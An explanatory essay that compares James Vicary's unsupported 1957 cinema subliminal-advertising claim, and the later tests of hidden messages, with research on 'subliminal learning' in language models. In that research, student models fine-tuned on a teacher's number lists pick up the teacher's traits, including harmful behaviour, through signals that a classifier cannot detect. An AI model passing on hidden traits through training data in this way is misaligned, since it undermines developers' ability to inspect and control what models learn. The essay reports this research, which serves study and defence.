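# The 1950s Subliminal Advertising Scare and How to Weigh Claims of Covert Influence

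## The two cases and the terms needed to compare them

Subliminal advertising is advertising that reaches people without their noticing it, such as a word shown on a screen too briefly to see. It became famous on 12 September 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary held a press conference in New York. According to *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013), Vicary said he had fitted a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, with a device that flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" over the film every five seconds, and that sales of both rose over six weeks. He never published his data, and later tests did not find the effect. The claim still led to rules against the practice, and many people went on believing it.

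In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a similar-sounding effect in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They instructed one model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model named owls as its favourite animal far more often than a comparison model did, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, and Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the effect occurs mainly when both models are the same.

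Both are claims of covert influence, meaning a change in behaviour caused by a signal that goes unnoticed by the person or system it affects, or by whoever inspects it. In the cinema, the audience supposedly failed to notice the signal, whereas in the AI case the people and software checking the numbers fail to notice it. "Subliminal" is an analogy in the AI case, because the claim does not require a language model to have a conscious mind.

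### The setting in 1957

Americans had been reading about hidden influence before Vicary's press conference. The journalist Vance Packard's best-seller *The Hidden Persuaders* had introduced them to motivation research, which used psychoanalytic ideas to work out why people buy what they buy. Its practitioners assumed that consumers do not always know their own motives. One of them, the Viennese psychologist Ernest Dichter, interviewed a hundred people about Ivory soap and told the advertising agency that bathing was an erotic experience. He told Chrysler that American men thought of a car as a kind of wife or mistress. Messaris points out that what anyone knows of Dichter's influence must ultimately come from Dichter or from other people in advertising, and they had a service to sell. Vicary had one to sell too, since he ran his own motivation research company.

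According to Schwarzkopf's encyclopedia entry *Hidden Persuaders*, Packard thought that such methods undermined the rational autonomy of citizens as well as shoppers, and so endangered liberal democracy. Schwarzkopf also says that Packard discussed Vicary's cinema test, and Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* says that Packard's book describes Vicary's claims in detail. Both seem to be mistaken. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history Appel wrote for the advertising agencies' trade association, says the book was already in shops when Vicary made his announcement, and Snopes notes that Packard did not use the term "subliminal advertising".

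In September 1950, during the Korean War, the American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing", adapted from a Chinese phrase, for what he described as an attack on the mind that America's Cold War enemies were perfecting. Pick observes in *The history of brainwashing* that Hunter was vague about the mechanism and relied on comparisons with witchcraft and voodoo. By the late 1950s, critics were applying the word to consumerism and corporate advertising in the United States, as Dunne shows in *A Cold War State of Mind*. When TIME reported on the two companies then selling subliminal techniques, it called the method "sly brainwashing".

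Historians disagree about how harshly to judge the public reaction. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, blames a paranoid and fearful intellectual climate and calls many of the reactions wildly overblown. Charles Acland, whose book Messaris reviews, is gentler, saying that people had a diffuse unease about new media and "subliminal" gave them a word for it. Neither account bears on whether the popcorn messages worked, because the public could have been both frightened and right.

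### Thresholds, perception and persuasion

By the 1950s, psychologists had been studying faint stimuli for seventy years. *On Small Differences in Sensation*, which Peirce and Jastrow presented in 1884, describes tests they ran on themselves with a modified post-office scale that pressed on a fingertip. The pressure rose slightly and then fell, or fell and then rose, in an order set by shuffled playing cards. The subject said which had happened and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all. In one series, Peirce rated 706 of his 1,125 judgments zero. He got 270 of those wrong, so he was right about 62 per cent of the time when he felt he was guessing, compared with the 50 per cent expected from chance.

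A threshold is the intensity or duration at which someone detects a stimulus on an agreed share of trials, and subliminal means below that threshold. Researchers have to agree on the share because no sharp line separates stimuli people detect from those they miss. Peirce and Jastrow found that errors followed a smooth probability curve, and they dismissed the fixed threshold as a false notion. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* reports that modern perception researchers have also abandoned the idea of a fixed threshold. The threshold also varies between people and from moment to moment. In *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, Brannon and Brock compare it to the amount of vodka in a vodka and tonic, which some drinkers notice sooner than others.

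"They didn't notice" can therefore mean two things. By a subjective test, people say they saw nothing. By an objective test, they cannot tell a trial with the stimulus from a trial without it any better than by guessing. Researchers often score the objective test with a measure called d-prime:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of "yes, something was there" answers when a word appeared, *F* is the share of "yes" answers when the screen was blank, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who says yes 69 per cent of the time with a word and 31 per cent without has a d-prime of about 1. Someone who says yes 60 per cent of the time in both cases has a d-prime of zero, because a general tendency to say yes does not raise the score.

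Both tests have problems. After a critique by the psychologist Charles Eriksen, many researchers gave up on self-reports, because people who say they saw nothing may only be reluctant to say they saw something. But the objective test is also flawed, as Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain in *New methods, old questions*. If people can perceive unconsciously, that ability might raise their guesses above chance, and the test would then count them as aware. The dispute is still open. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, used a procedure designed to remove response bias and found no evidence of unconscious perception. But *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* reports that people sorted city scenes from natural ones better than chance on trials where they said they couldn't identify the picture.

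Even if unconscious perception happens, it would not be enough to establish Vicary's claim. Subliminal perception means only that a stimulus people are unaware of has some measurable effect on them. Subliminal persuasion means that such stimuli change beliefs, feelings or behaviour on a larger scale, usually through mass media. A Fairleigh Dickinson University magazine article draws this distinction and quotes Norman Dixon, a leading researcher on the subject, who accepted subliminal perception but had not seen a "shred of valid published evidence" that anyone could use it for mind control.

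In a 1980 experiment, William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc flashed octagons too fast for viewers to make out. A few minutes later, the viewers preferred those octagons to shapes they had not been shown. Other laboratories reproduced this result, but preferring a shape on a questionnaire does not show that a flashed message can make people buy popcorn, which is what an advertiser wants. Brannon and Brock, writing in the 1990s, knew of no evidence that a subliminal message had effects lasting longer than a few minutes, or that a weak stimulus could win out over the stronger sights, sounds and thoughts competing with it.

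### Priming, control groups, effect size and power

The octagons are a case of priming, a change in the response to one thing because of earlier exposure to another. In masked priming, the earlier stimulus, called the prime, appears briefly, and a pattern shown just before or after hides it. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, describe the standard design. In one block of trials, people respond to a visible target, and the experimenter checks whether the hidden prime alters their responses. In another block, the same people try to identify the primes themselves. If they do no better than chance, but the primes altered their responses, the experimenter concludes that they processed the primes without awareness.

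To show that the prime did anything, an experiment needs a control group, which gets identical treatment except for the signal under test. *The Psychology of Suggestion* (1898), by Boris Sidis, describes an experiment that lacked one. Sidis whispered "The Subliminal Consciousness, by Mr. Myers" where a friend could hear only an indistinct murmur, then hypnotised the friend and pressed him to guess the words. The friend offered "My", then "consciousness", then "sub". Sidis had not pressed him to guess while he was awake, or tried the same thing on somebody who had heard a different phrase, so he could not rule out that the friend might well have guessed "consciousness" just from knowing him.

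In 2005 Rob Holland and colleagues reported a better experiment, which Scientific American describes. They asked 56 students to list five things they planned to do over the next few days. Half of the students sat in a room that smelled faintly of citrus cleaner, a smell they did not report noticing. In that half, 36 per cent listed cleaning, compared with 11 per cent of the others. The effect size, or the size of the difference, was 25 percentage points. Effect size is separate from how confident anyone can be that the true difference is not zero. With 28 students in each group, 25 points is about seven people.

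Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By the usual convention, a difference counts as detected only if chance alone would produce one at least that big less than 5 per cent of the time. If the smell really raised the share from 11 to 36 per cent, a rough calculation gives a study of this size about a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. If the true rise were only ten points, the chance would drop to about one in six, and a study would need about 210 people per group to reach the customary power of 80 per cent.

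A study with low power can easily miss a real effect, and it tends to exaggerate any effect it does find. If the true difference is ten points, a study with 28 people in each group will reach statistical significance only when the observed difference happens to be around twenty points, about double the true one. Low power also affects tests of awareness. With too few trials, a test will tend to indicate that people didn't see the prime even when they did.

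### How one model trains another

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. What it writes depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, which its developers adjust during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added matrix, whose size depends on a number called its rank. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It shapes the model's answers for as long as it stays there, without any training.

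In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They routinely do this, often to get a smaller or cheaper model. The worry behind subliminal learning is that the student may also pick up traits the developers didn't intend to teach it.

The procedure is easiest to follow in van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría's (2026) repeat of the experiment, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They made a teacher by giving an ordinary model a system prompt like "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, threw out any answer that was not a properly formatted list, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student never received the system prompt. They trained a second student, the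 control, in the same way on numbers that the model had produced without any system prompt. They then asked both students neutral questions about their favourites.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defines a student's preference for owls narrowly, as the proportion of its answers to questions about its favorite animal that contain the word "owl." It also makes some teachers with a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, instead of a system prompt, and finds that this works as well.

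### Four questions for any claim of covert influence

Whether the claim is about people or about models, the evidence has to answer these:

1. Did the signal arrive?
2. Did it go unnoticed, and by what test?
3. Did behaviour change against a proper comparison?
4. Is the effect large and lasting enough to matter outside the test?

Some products sold as subliminal fail even the first requirement. Brannon and Brock recount that sound engineers analysed commercial self-help tapes said to carry hidden encouragement and found waves, crickets and birds but no sign of speech. A flashed message can also be so short or dim that viewers effectively receive nothing. With language models, by contrast, researchers have the training file and know that the student model received all of it, but they cannot identify the part that carries the preference for owls.

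On the second, a cinema audience's failure to complain is a very weak test, and a forced choice between "word" and "no word" is much stronger. The AI experiments include a roughly comparable test. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result applies only to that classifier, and a better one might detect a difference.

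The comparison in the third question has to rule out other causes of the result. Popcorn sales also depend on the film, the weather and who happens to come. Fine-tuning on any numbers might shift a model's answers about animals, so the experiment needs a control student. AI researchers can start both students as exact copies, which psychologists can't do with people. But like Vicary's test, theirs can produce many measurements that share the same source of error. Vicary said that 45,699 people had sat through his test, but they all sat in one cinema, so anything peculiar to that cinema over those six weeks affected all of them. Similarly, ten thousand answers from one student model all reflect anything peculiar to its single training run.

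As for the fourth, the psychologist who wrote the Scientific American article, and who has run such experiments, thinks a subliminal slogan could work only if it were short, came close to the moment of decision and matched something the person already wanted. Messaris points out that studies of subliminal advertising have not compared hidden messages with plain ones. A hidden message may work better than no message but worse than a plain one. Duration is less of a problem for the AI claim, because fine-tuning leaves a lasting change in the model. The doubt about that claim is which kinds of trait can pass from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues list the simplicity of favourite animals and trees as a limitation of their study, but Nature Asia reports that they also found that a student trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher produced harmful answers.

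## Vicary's announcement: a result without data

On 12 September 1957, James Vicary and the executives of a new firm, the Subliminal Projection Company, told reporters in New York about a test in a cinema. The Wall Street Journal ran a long account the next day, much of which Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine has reprinted. According to that account, several men had fitted a mechanism to the projector of a New Jersey cinema some months earlier. During the six-week test, which 45,699 people attended, Coca-Cola sales reportedly rose 18.1 per cent above the cinema's usual level, and popcorn sales rose 57.7 per cent. The Journal's reporter was wary, using the phrases "reportedly" and "it is claimed" and opening with a joke about flying saucers.

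The trade weekly Advertising Age gave slightly different numbers. Its report, quoted by Saegert in *Advertising, Subliminal*, put the popcorn increase at 57.5 per cent, the attendance at "some 45,000", and the length of each flash at up to 1/3000 of a second. Most later writers use 57.5. One of the reporters probably misheard or miscopied the figure. The difference of a fifth of a percentage point hardly matters, but nobody can tell which figure is right, because Vicary never released a sheet of figures to check them against.

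Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), another trade magazine, reported that the company flashed a Coca-Cola symbol on a screen in front of reporters at a demonstration in New York that September. The reporters therefore had reason to believe that a machine existed, but they had only Vicary's word for the claim about popcorn sales.

### What Vicary kept back and what he was selling

Vicary refused to release his data or say where the cinema was, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* He said the details were part of a confidential patent. That was a fair reason for not explaining how the projector worked, but a poor one for withholding the sales records, since a competitor could not have learned how it worked from daily popcorn takings.

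A patent would not have been evidence of the effect either. A rival company, Precon Process and Equipment, received one for its own subliminal technique in 1962. Vokey (2013), in *Subliminal Messages*, explains that Precon only had to show that its device could insert hidden messages, not that they influenced anybody. Vokey also says that advertisers and psychologists repeatedly asked Vicary to publish his study, and that the closest he came was a credulous summary in a magazine for high-school students.

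Vicary was already known for measuring how often people blinked, which he took as a sign of tension. He had a new company, and Messaris recounts that he hoped the cinema test would launch an advertising business built on the tachistoscope, a projector that can show an image for a tiny fraction of a second. Stuart Rogers, who was studying psychology at a Long Island college that autumn, alleged decades later that Vicary had been out of work and was offering himself to large corporations as a consultant on retainer while he developed the method.

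Vicary's commercial interest makes it a bigger problem that he was the only source for the figures. It doesn't prove that he made anything up, since many companies test their own products honestly.

Some of his potential customers were unimpressed. Walter Weir, an executive at the advertising agency Donahue & Coe, had seen the technique. In *Subliminal Projection*, he asked why a business would pay for a weak impression when a strong one cost the same. He expected the method to die out like other advertising fads, and suggested that anyone using it check that the audience wasn't blinking in time with the flashes, which looks like a dig at Vicary's earlier research.

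Vicary soon sounded more modest. In November he stressed to Broadcasting Telecasting that the messages could reach only psychologically receptive viewers. He also said he would welcome reasonable regulation. In January 1958, when the company was seeking permission to go on television, Motion Picture Daily (1958) reported his view that a broadcaster should announce the technique before and after the programme and show the message openly first. He thought the technique "ethical" on those terms, though the moviegoers in New Jersey had received no such warning.

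If the flashes worked only on receptive viewers, the popcorn figure implies a surprisingly large number of them. Suppose that one moviegoer in five normally bought popcorn and that each buyer took one box. A 57.5 per cent rise would bring the number of buyers to between 31 and 32 in every hundred, so the flashes would have swayed about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have gone without. The qualification also makes the claim harder to test, because anyone who fails to respond can be called unreceptive unless the researcher says beforehand how to recognise a receptive viewer. Vicary doesn't seem to have done so.

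### Could 45,699 people have been there?

Six weeks is 42 days, so 45,699 patrons averages about 1,088 a day. Whether that is believable depends on which cinema it was, which is in some doubt. The Wall Street Journal's account identified it only as a New Jersey cinema. The version of the Advertising Age report that Saegert quotes has "Fort Lee" in brackets. AEF's *"Subliminal" Advertising*, a teaching unit from an advertising education foundation, names the Lee Theatre. But Fort Lee had other cinemas over the years, and Cinema Treasures' *New Sharon Cinema* shows that one of them, the Grant-Lee, had opened by 1944 and was still open in 1950.

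The attendance is possible if the theater was the Lee. Pagano, in *Lee Theater*, says it had 1,500 seats when it opened in 1951. A reader commenting on Cinema Treasures' *Lee Theater* reports that a 1951 trade yearbook listed 1,750. At 1,088 people a day, a single daily showing would have filled between 62 and 73 per cent of the seats, and two would have each filled about a third on average.

That would have been good attendance to sustain every day for six weeks, but the theater could have held that many. The six-week total would also be a count of tickets rather than of different people, since someone who went every week would have been counted six times.

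None of this confirms the figure. Charles Acland, the historian whose book Messaris reviews, thinks it may have been a "wild estimate". A number as exact as 45,699 looks as if it came from ticket sales, which cinemas record. Vicary could have shown a reporter that record without revealing anything about his machine.

Even the date and the film are uncertain. Vokey puts the test in 1956, while AEF puts it in the summer of 1957, during showings of *Picnic*. *Picnic* came out in the winter of 1955–56, so it would have been well over a year old by then. The Wall Street Journal had described the audience as watching "Hollywood's newest epics", in the plural, and Messaris notes that *Picnic* entered the story only afterwards.

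### What a flash of 1/3000 of a second involves

A frame of cinema film stays on the screen for 1/24 of a second, 125 times as long as Vicary's flashes, so he could not have produced them by splicing words into the film. He needed a second light source with a very fast shutter to project the words over the picture, and Advertising Age did report him as describing "very brief overlays of light". Messaris tried the simpler method of inserting the words into the footage. He put Vicary's two messages into a clip from *Picnic* for a thirtieth of a second each, the length of an American television frame, and found that viewers may not be able to read them but can tell that something is there.

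Television made the problem worse. In December 1957, SMPTE's *83d Convention Papers*, published by the American society of film and television engineers, asked in its news pages how anyone could put a 1/3000-second image on a television screen when the set needed a hundred times as long to draw one frame. Vicary told *Broadcasting Telecasting* that his company had found a way around this, but he declined to describe it.

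A very short flash can still be visible. Over brief periods the eye responds to the total amount of light it receives, so brightness matters as much as duration. A photographer's electronic flash can last less than a thousandth of a second, and everyone in the room sees it. The contemporary reports don't say how bright or large the words "eat popcorn" were, or what was on the screen behind them, so we can't tell whether the audience could have picked them up, even unconsciously. According to the article in SMPTE's journal, the New York company's method made the image dimmer as it made it faster, which could easily leave nothing for the eye to detect.

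Vokey thinks this is what happened, arguing that messages flashed for a third of a millisecond fall well below the threshold even on an objective test and so could have had no effect. He may well be right, but his argument rests on the duration of the flash, and his conclusion wouldn't follow if the lamp were bright enough.

Weir also noticed that the words consisted of light added to the picture, so they would disappear against a pale background and their visibility would vary from scene to scene. He doubted that a viewer would get any stimulus at all from words projected onto a film about climbing Everest, and recommended *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* instead.

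Even if every flash reached the audience, a two-hour film with one flash every five seconds would have shown the message 1,440 times, for a total of slightly less than half a second. When the company demonstrated its process in Washington in January 1958, Motion Picture Daily reported flashes of a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as those claimed for the cinema. Officials and journalists were therefore judging a process quite different from the one that had supposedly sold the popcorn.

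### What else could have sold the popcorn?

Vicary compared sales during the test with the cinema's "usual" sales. He didn't say which weeks counted as usual, or whether he was comparing total sales or sales per customer. If he used totals, a popular film could have produced the whole result. A cinema that normally sells 700 tickets a day will sell about 55 per cent more popcorn when it sells 1,088, even if each customer buys the same amount as before.

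Vicary mentioned no control group, and Saegert lists what a proper baseline would have had to match, including the day of the week, the hour, the weather, the season, the kind of audience and the stock on hand. Changes in the lobby, such as a cheaper box of popcorn or a machine moved closer to the door, could also have affected sales. The AEF unit's imagined scene is a hot afternoon when a polio scare has made swimming pools seem dangerous and the cinema is a cheap place to keep cool. The scene is not a weather record, but such a summer would plausibly have helped a refreshment stand.

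Heat doesn't explain the pattern very well, though, because it should have helped cold drinks more than popcorn, and the reported rise in popcorn sales was three times the rise in Coca-Cola sales. A bigger audience doesn't explain the gap either, since it should have raised both by roughly the same proportion. If the numbers were real, something must have affected popcorn in particular, perhaps the message, a new popcorn machine, or chance. Vokey points out that Vicary never explained why his method worked so much better for popcorn than for Coca-Cola.

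The decimal points make the figures look more reliable than they are. An increase from 40 boxes of popcorn to 63 is exactly 57.5 per cent, and an increase from 72 drinks to 85 is 18.1 per cent. A stand's sales could change that much from one evening to the next. Without the underlying counts, we cannot tell whether the percentages summarise thousands of purchases or a few dozen.

It is also unclear what behaviour Vicary thought he had changed. Saegert asks whether people who never bought refreshments started to, whether regular buyers bought more or only bought earlier, and whether people who usually drank Pepsi switched to Coke. Coca-Cola would pay to win customers from Pepsi, but it would gain little from a message that only brought its own customers to the counter before the interval.

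A much better test would have cost almost nothing. Vicary said he had the machine in place for six weeks. He could have picked 21 of those 42 days at random to run it, kept the schedule from the refreshment staff, and compared popcorn and Coca-Cola sales per ticket on days with and without the flashes. If sales per ticket normally varied from day to day by about 20 per cent of their average, the uncertainty in the comparison (its standard error) would have been about 6 per cent. An 18 per cent rise in Coca-Cola sales would have been about three times that, and a 57.5 per cent rise in popcorn sales about nine times. Six weeks was therefore plenty of time to demonstrate effects as big as the ones Vicary announced.

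### Did the test take place at all?

Writers who call the experiment a hoax can mean different things. Some mean that nobody ever ran a machine in the cinema. Others accept that it ran and say that sales didn't change. Vicary may also have collected a few numbers and passed them off as a large study. The figures are worthless as evidence in every case, but what one can fairly accuse him of depends on which account is true.

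The best-known evidence that no test took place comes from Rogers, who wrote in 1992 that the cinema's manager had told him so, but his account calls for caution. Pagano records that the Lee closed at the end of 1972 and that its owners demolished it the following year, so Rogers either spoke to the manager at least twenty years before publishing the conversation or spoke to a former manager about events long past. And if Vicary's cinema was a different one in Fort Lee, a manager of the Lee could have truthfully denied the story.

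There is also evidence that the experiment took place. In an article carried by the Australian trade magazine B&T, Phil Tinline of the BBC reports that the cinema's manager told Motion Picture Daily that the experiment had had no impact. This contradicts both the manager in Rogers's account, who said there was no experiment, and Vicary, who said it worked. Tinline's article swaps the popcorn and Coca-Cola percentages, but the manager's remark is hard to explain as a slip of that kind. The manager had no obvious reason to tell a trade paper that an experiment had failed if he knew it had never taken place.

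In 1962 Vicary gave an interview to Fred Danzig of Advertising Age, which many retellings describe as a confession of fraud. Vokey writes that Vicary admitted he had "made the whole thing up". But the words Vokey then quotes, taken from the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, are milder. Vicary said the company had done no research "except what was needed for filing a patent". He described his stake in the firm as minor and his data as "too small to be meaningful".

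Other accounts of the interview are similar. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* quotes the remark about the data and reports no confession. B&T reports Vicary as saying that he hadn't done enough research to go public. According to The Straight Dope, he called the affair a "gimmick". This is the most damaging word anyone attributes to him, but it could describe a publicity stunt based on a weak test as well as one based on no test. Fairleigh Dickinson University's *A Congressional Matter* quotes him saying ruefully that all he achieved was to put a new word into circulation, and that a man who named products for a living should have his head examined for choosing "subliminal".

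In these quotations Vicary withdraws his evidence, but he does not say that the test never happened or that he invented the percentages. Still, the withdrawal does more damage to his 1957 account than he seems to have acknowledged. Six weeks of sales to 45,699 people would have been a large amount of data, whatever its other faults, so if he had too little data to mean anything, his description of the test was false. Even if he honestly calculated 57.5 per cent from a few dozen boxes of popcorn, he could not honestly have presented it as the result of the study he described.

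The interview also rests on Vicary's word, which weakens it as evidence. By 1962 the Subliminal Projection Company had gone out of business and the public had spent years denouncing its technique, so he had a motive to play down the research and the share in the firm that he once had a motive to exaggerate.

Historians who have gone back to the sources describe the test more cautiously than the retellings do. Fullerton, working from contemporary accounts, calls it "supposedly successful", which leaves open what was done in the cinema. Messaris considers Acland's account the most carefully documented so far and describes Acland as sceptical about at least some of the details, which is a weaker claim than that the whole episode was fiction. Vicary's papers are at the University of Connecticut, and a letter from the cinema or sales figures found among them could still change this account.

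On the evidence so far, it is most likely that somebody ran the machine in a Fort Lee cinema for a time and that it made no noticeable difference to sales. This fits the manager's remark to Motion Picture Daily, the existence of a working device and Vicary's own reference to a small amount of data. Only the account from Rogers's manager clearly contradicts it. But the case depends on a few second-hand reports, and a little new evidence could overturn it.

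### The psychologists' verdict

In the summer of 1958, before the interview, University of Michigan psychologists James McConnell, Richard Cutler and Elton McNeil assessed subliminal advertising in *American Psychologist* and dismissed the cinema test as vague and uncontrolled. Scientific American's *Don't Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958) summarised their article a month later.

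They reached that verdict without having to decide whether Vicary was lying. Even if every word at the press conference had been true, the test would still have lacked a control group. Their criticism was therefore easier to support than an accusation of fraud, which needs evidence about what Vicary knew and did.

They still took the ethics seriously. Their profession's code forbade using psychological techniques for "devious purposes", and they worried that public disgust at subliminal advertising would spread to psychologists through "a kind of guilt by association". One can object to an attempt to influence people secretly without believing it worked.

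The press conference is good evidence of what Vicary claimed, when he claimed it and what he hoped to sell. The demonstration added some evidence that his company had a projector. To show that the flashes sold popcorn, he needed the ticket count, the refreshment stand's takings before and during the test, and a log of when the machine was running. The cinema would have kept the first two for its own accounts. Vicary never produced these records, though he had nearly five years to do so between the press conference and the interview.

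## Tests on audiences and buyers outside the laboratory

By the end of September 1957, about two weeks after Vicary's press conference, the television station WTWO in Bangor, Maine, had begun trying hidden messages on its viewers. Its president, Murray Carpenter, wanted to know whether the words "WRITE W-TWO" would bring in more letters. The station's film-strip programmes already openly invited comments, and on some days they also carried the hidden message. According to Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*, the message took up about a quarter of the screen's height for one frame in every 250, or roughly once every 11 seconds. Each appearance would have lasted as long as an ordinary film frame, far longer than the flashes Vicary claimed.

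Carpenter ran the message on Monday, Wednesday and Friday one week and on Tuesday and Thursday the next. Over two weeks, he tested each weekday once with the message and once without, so a habit such as writing letters at the weekend could not be mistaken for an effect of the message. This was a much better comparison than Vicary's "usual" sales. After two months, Carpenter told the magazine, "We can't yet tell if it does anything."

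Carpenter gave no letter counts, so it is hard to know how large a difference he could have missed. He also alternated days with and without the message. A letter written on Monday night arrives on Tuesday or Wednesday, so many letters would have been counted under the wrong condition. Alternating by week would have reduced this problem. Carpenter couldn't see the message himself, but his engineer said he sometimes saw it, so it was probably close to the threshold of perception.

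According to the same article, a radio station in Longview, Texas, was selling local shops short audible phrases played over music. Its manager reported that clients were pleased, but he had no comparison to show whether the phrases worked. Carpenter, who did have a comparison, found no effect.

### "Phone now"

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) ran the best-known test early in 1958, during a popular programme called *Close-Up*. Later accounts disagree about the hidden message. Vokey gives it as "Call Now", and The Straight Dope gives it as "telephone now". An Advertising Age headline from 10 February 1958 settles the wording: "'Phone now' said CBC subliminally — but nobody did". Van Rillaer (2003) cites the story in *L'imposture de James Vicary sur le conditionnement subliminal*.

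Van Rillaer reports 325 flashes in a Saturday broadcast. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, cites the same 1958 report but gives 352 flashes on a Sunday. The Straight Dope also gives 352, so Van Rillaer probably swapped two digits. In a half-hour programme, 352 flashes is about one every five seconds, the rate Vicary claimed for the cinema.

Pratkanis reports that telephone use did not rise during the programme and that nobody rang the station. The CBC told viewers that it had sent a hidden message and asked them to guess what it was. Close to 500 people wrote in (The Straight Dope's "thousands" looks like an exaggeration), and none guessed correctly. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty while watching, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn claim.

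The lack of calls to the station is stronger evidence than the telephone traffic. Traffic varies from one evening to the next, so a rise of one or two per cent would be easy to miss. But few people would normally ring a station in the middle of a programme, so even a tiny response should stand out. If one viewer in a thousand had obeyed, an audience of 100,000 would have produced 100 calls. However, "phone now" didn't specify whom to phone, and viewers who obeyed might have rung a friend or relative instead. The CBC also tested only one broadcast, and The Straight Dope describes the test as publicly announced, which may have put some viewers on their guard.

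At a San Francisco conference that year, some 300 broadcasters and advertising people did no better than the Canadians. They watched a film with a repeated hidden message for Coca-Cola and then wrote down what they thought it was advertising. Television Digest (1958) reported that the most common guesses were Chrysler and Wrigley's gum and that nobody named Coca-Cola, even though it was one of the two products in Vicary's story. This suggests that the audience could not read the message, but nobody measured whether they drank more Coke afterwards.

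One reported test was much closer to Vicary's own. Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged him to repeat the experiment under controlled conditions, with an independent research firm supervising. According to Pratkanis, purchases of Coke and popcorn did not change. This would be the most damaging result if it came with attendance and sales figures, but Pratkanis gives none, and his source is a 1984 article by Weir, written about a quarter of a century after the events.

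### Indianapolis: a hidden message against a plain one

In 1959 De Fleur and Petranoff, of Indiana University, published a test comparing hidden messages with ordinary advertisements. By Van Rillaer's account, they advertised a food product on an Indianapolis television station. Sales rose by a statistically insignificant 1 per cent in a week of hidden messages, and by 282 per cent in another week of ordinary advertisements designed to attract as much attention as possible.

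The ordinary advertisements acted as a positive control, a treatment that researchers include because they expect it to work. Their success showed that the station was reaching buyers and that the sales records could register a change. If they had failed too, the most likely explanation would have been that few people were watching or that the shops had run out of stock. The Bangor and CBC tests had no such check. The Indianapolis test is also an exception to Messaris's complaint that nobody had compared hidden advertising with ordinary advertising.

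The test covered only one product in one city, and any other difference between the two weeks, such as the price, would have affected the comparison. Van Rillaer took the figures from a textbook, and he gets other details wrong, such as the length of Vicary's flashes, which he gives as three thousandths of a second, nine times the correct figure. Still, a copying error alone would not explain the difference between 1 per cent and 282 per cent.

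None of the television tests could reproduce Vicary's exposure, because a television set draws its picture too slowly. They were at best replications with a longer flash. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that engineers in 1957 expected viewers to notice a message even if they couldn't read it. A longer flash also delivers more light, which should have helped the message get through. Someone could still argue that a hidden message works only when nobody suspects it is there, but Vicary could not easily argue this while trying to sell the method to television.

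### Swapping the labels on self-help tapes

The viewers who wrote to the CBC to say they felt hungry had received no message about food. They seem to have felt what they expected a hidden message to make them feel. Pratkanis, Jay Eskenazi and Anthony Greenwald designed an experiment in Santa Cruz, California, that could separate the effect of such expectations from the effect of the message.

The researchers used commercial self-help tapes, by then a business worth more than $50 million. Listeners heard classical music. According to the manufacturer, the self-esteem tapes also carried inaudible sentences such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem", and the memory tapes carried similar ones about remembering. The researchers advertised for people who wanted these benefits, since they were the most likely customers. Each volunteer took three tests of self-esteem and three of memory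 and then received a tape at random. Half the tapes had the wrong label. The volunteers listened every day for five weeks, the period the manufacturer recommended, then retook the tests and said whether they thought the tape had worked.

Two further runs used different tapes. *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for all 237 people. "Double-blind" means that neither the listeners nor the staff dealing with them knew which tape anyone really had.

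Some algebra shows why the researchers swapped the labels. Suppose a listener's self-esteem score changes by *g* for general reasons, such as the passage of time, by a further *c* if the hidden self-esteem content works, and by a further *e* if the listener's expectation of higher self-esteem itself raises the score.

| Hidden content | Label | Change in self-esteem score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | Self-esteem | *g* + *c* + *e* |
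| Self-esteem | Memory | *g* + *c* |
| Memory | Self-esteem | *g* + *e* |
| Memory | Memory | *g* |

An ordinary customer is in the top row and can't tell which of the three amounts caused the change. A trial with only correct labels would compare the top row with the bottom one and get *c* + *e*, so a tape with no effective content could look useful. Swapping the labels lets the researchers compare people who had the same label but different content. Subtracting the third row from the first, or the fourth from the second, gives *c*.

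The sums treat the effects of content and expectation as additive. If the content worked only on people who believed in it, the first subtraction would give a bigger answer than the second, so the design could detect that too.

The tapes' content made no detectable difference to memory or self-esteem. Scores on both rose somewhat whichever tape people had. Yet more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in the area named on the label. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says*, an account of the first run, reported that people with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as people with "memory" tapes to say their self-esteem had risen. Pratkanis called this an "illusory placebo" effect. With an ordinary placebo, people improve because they expect to, but here the label changed what people believed about their progress without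 a matching change in their scores.

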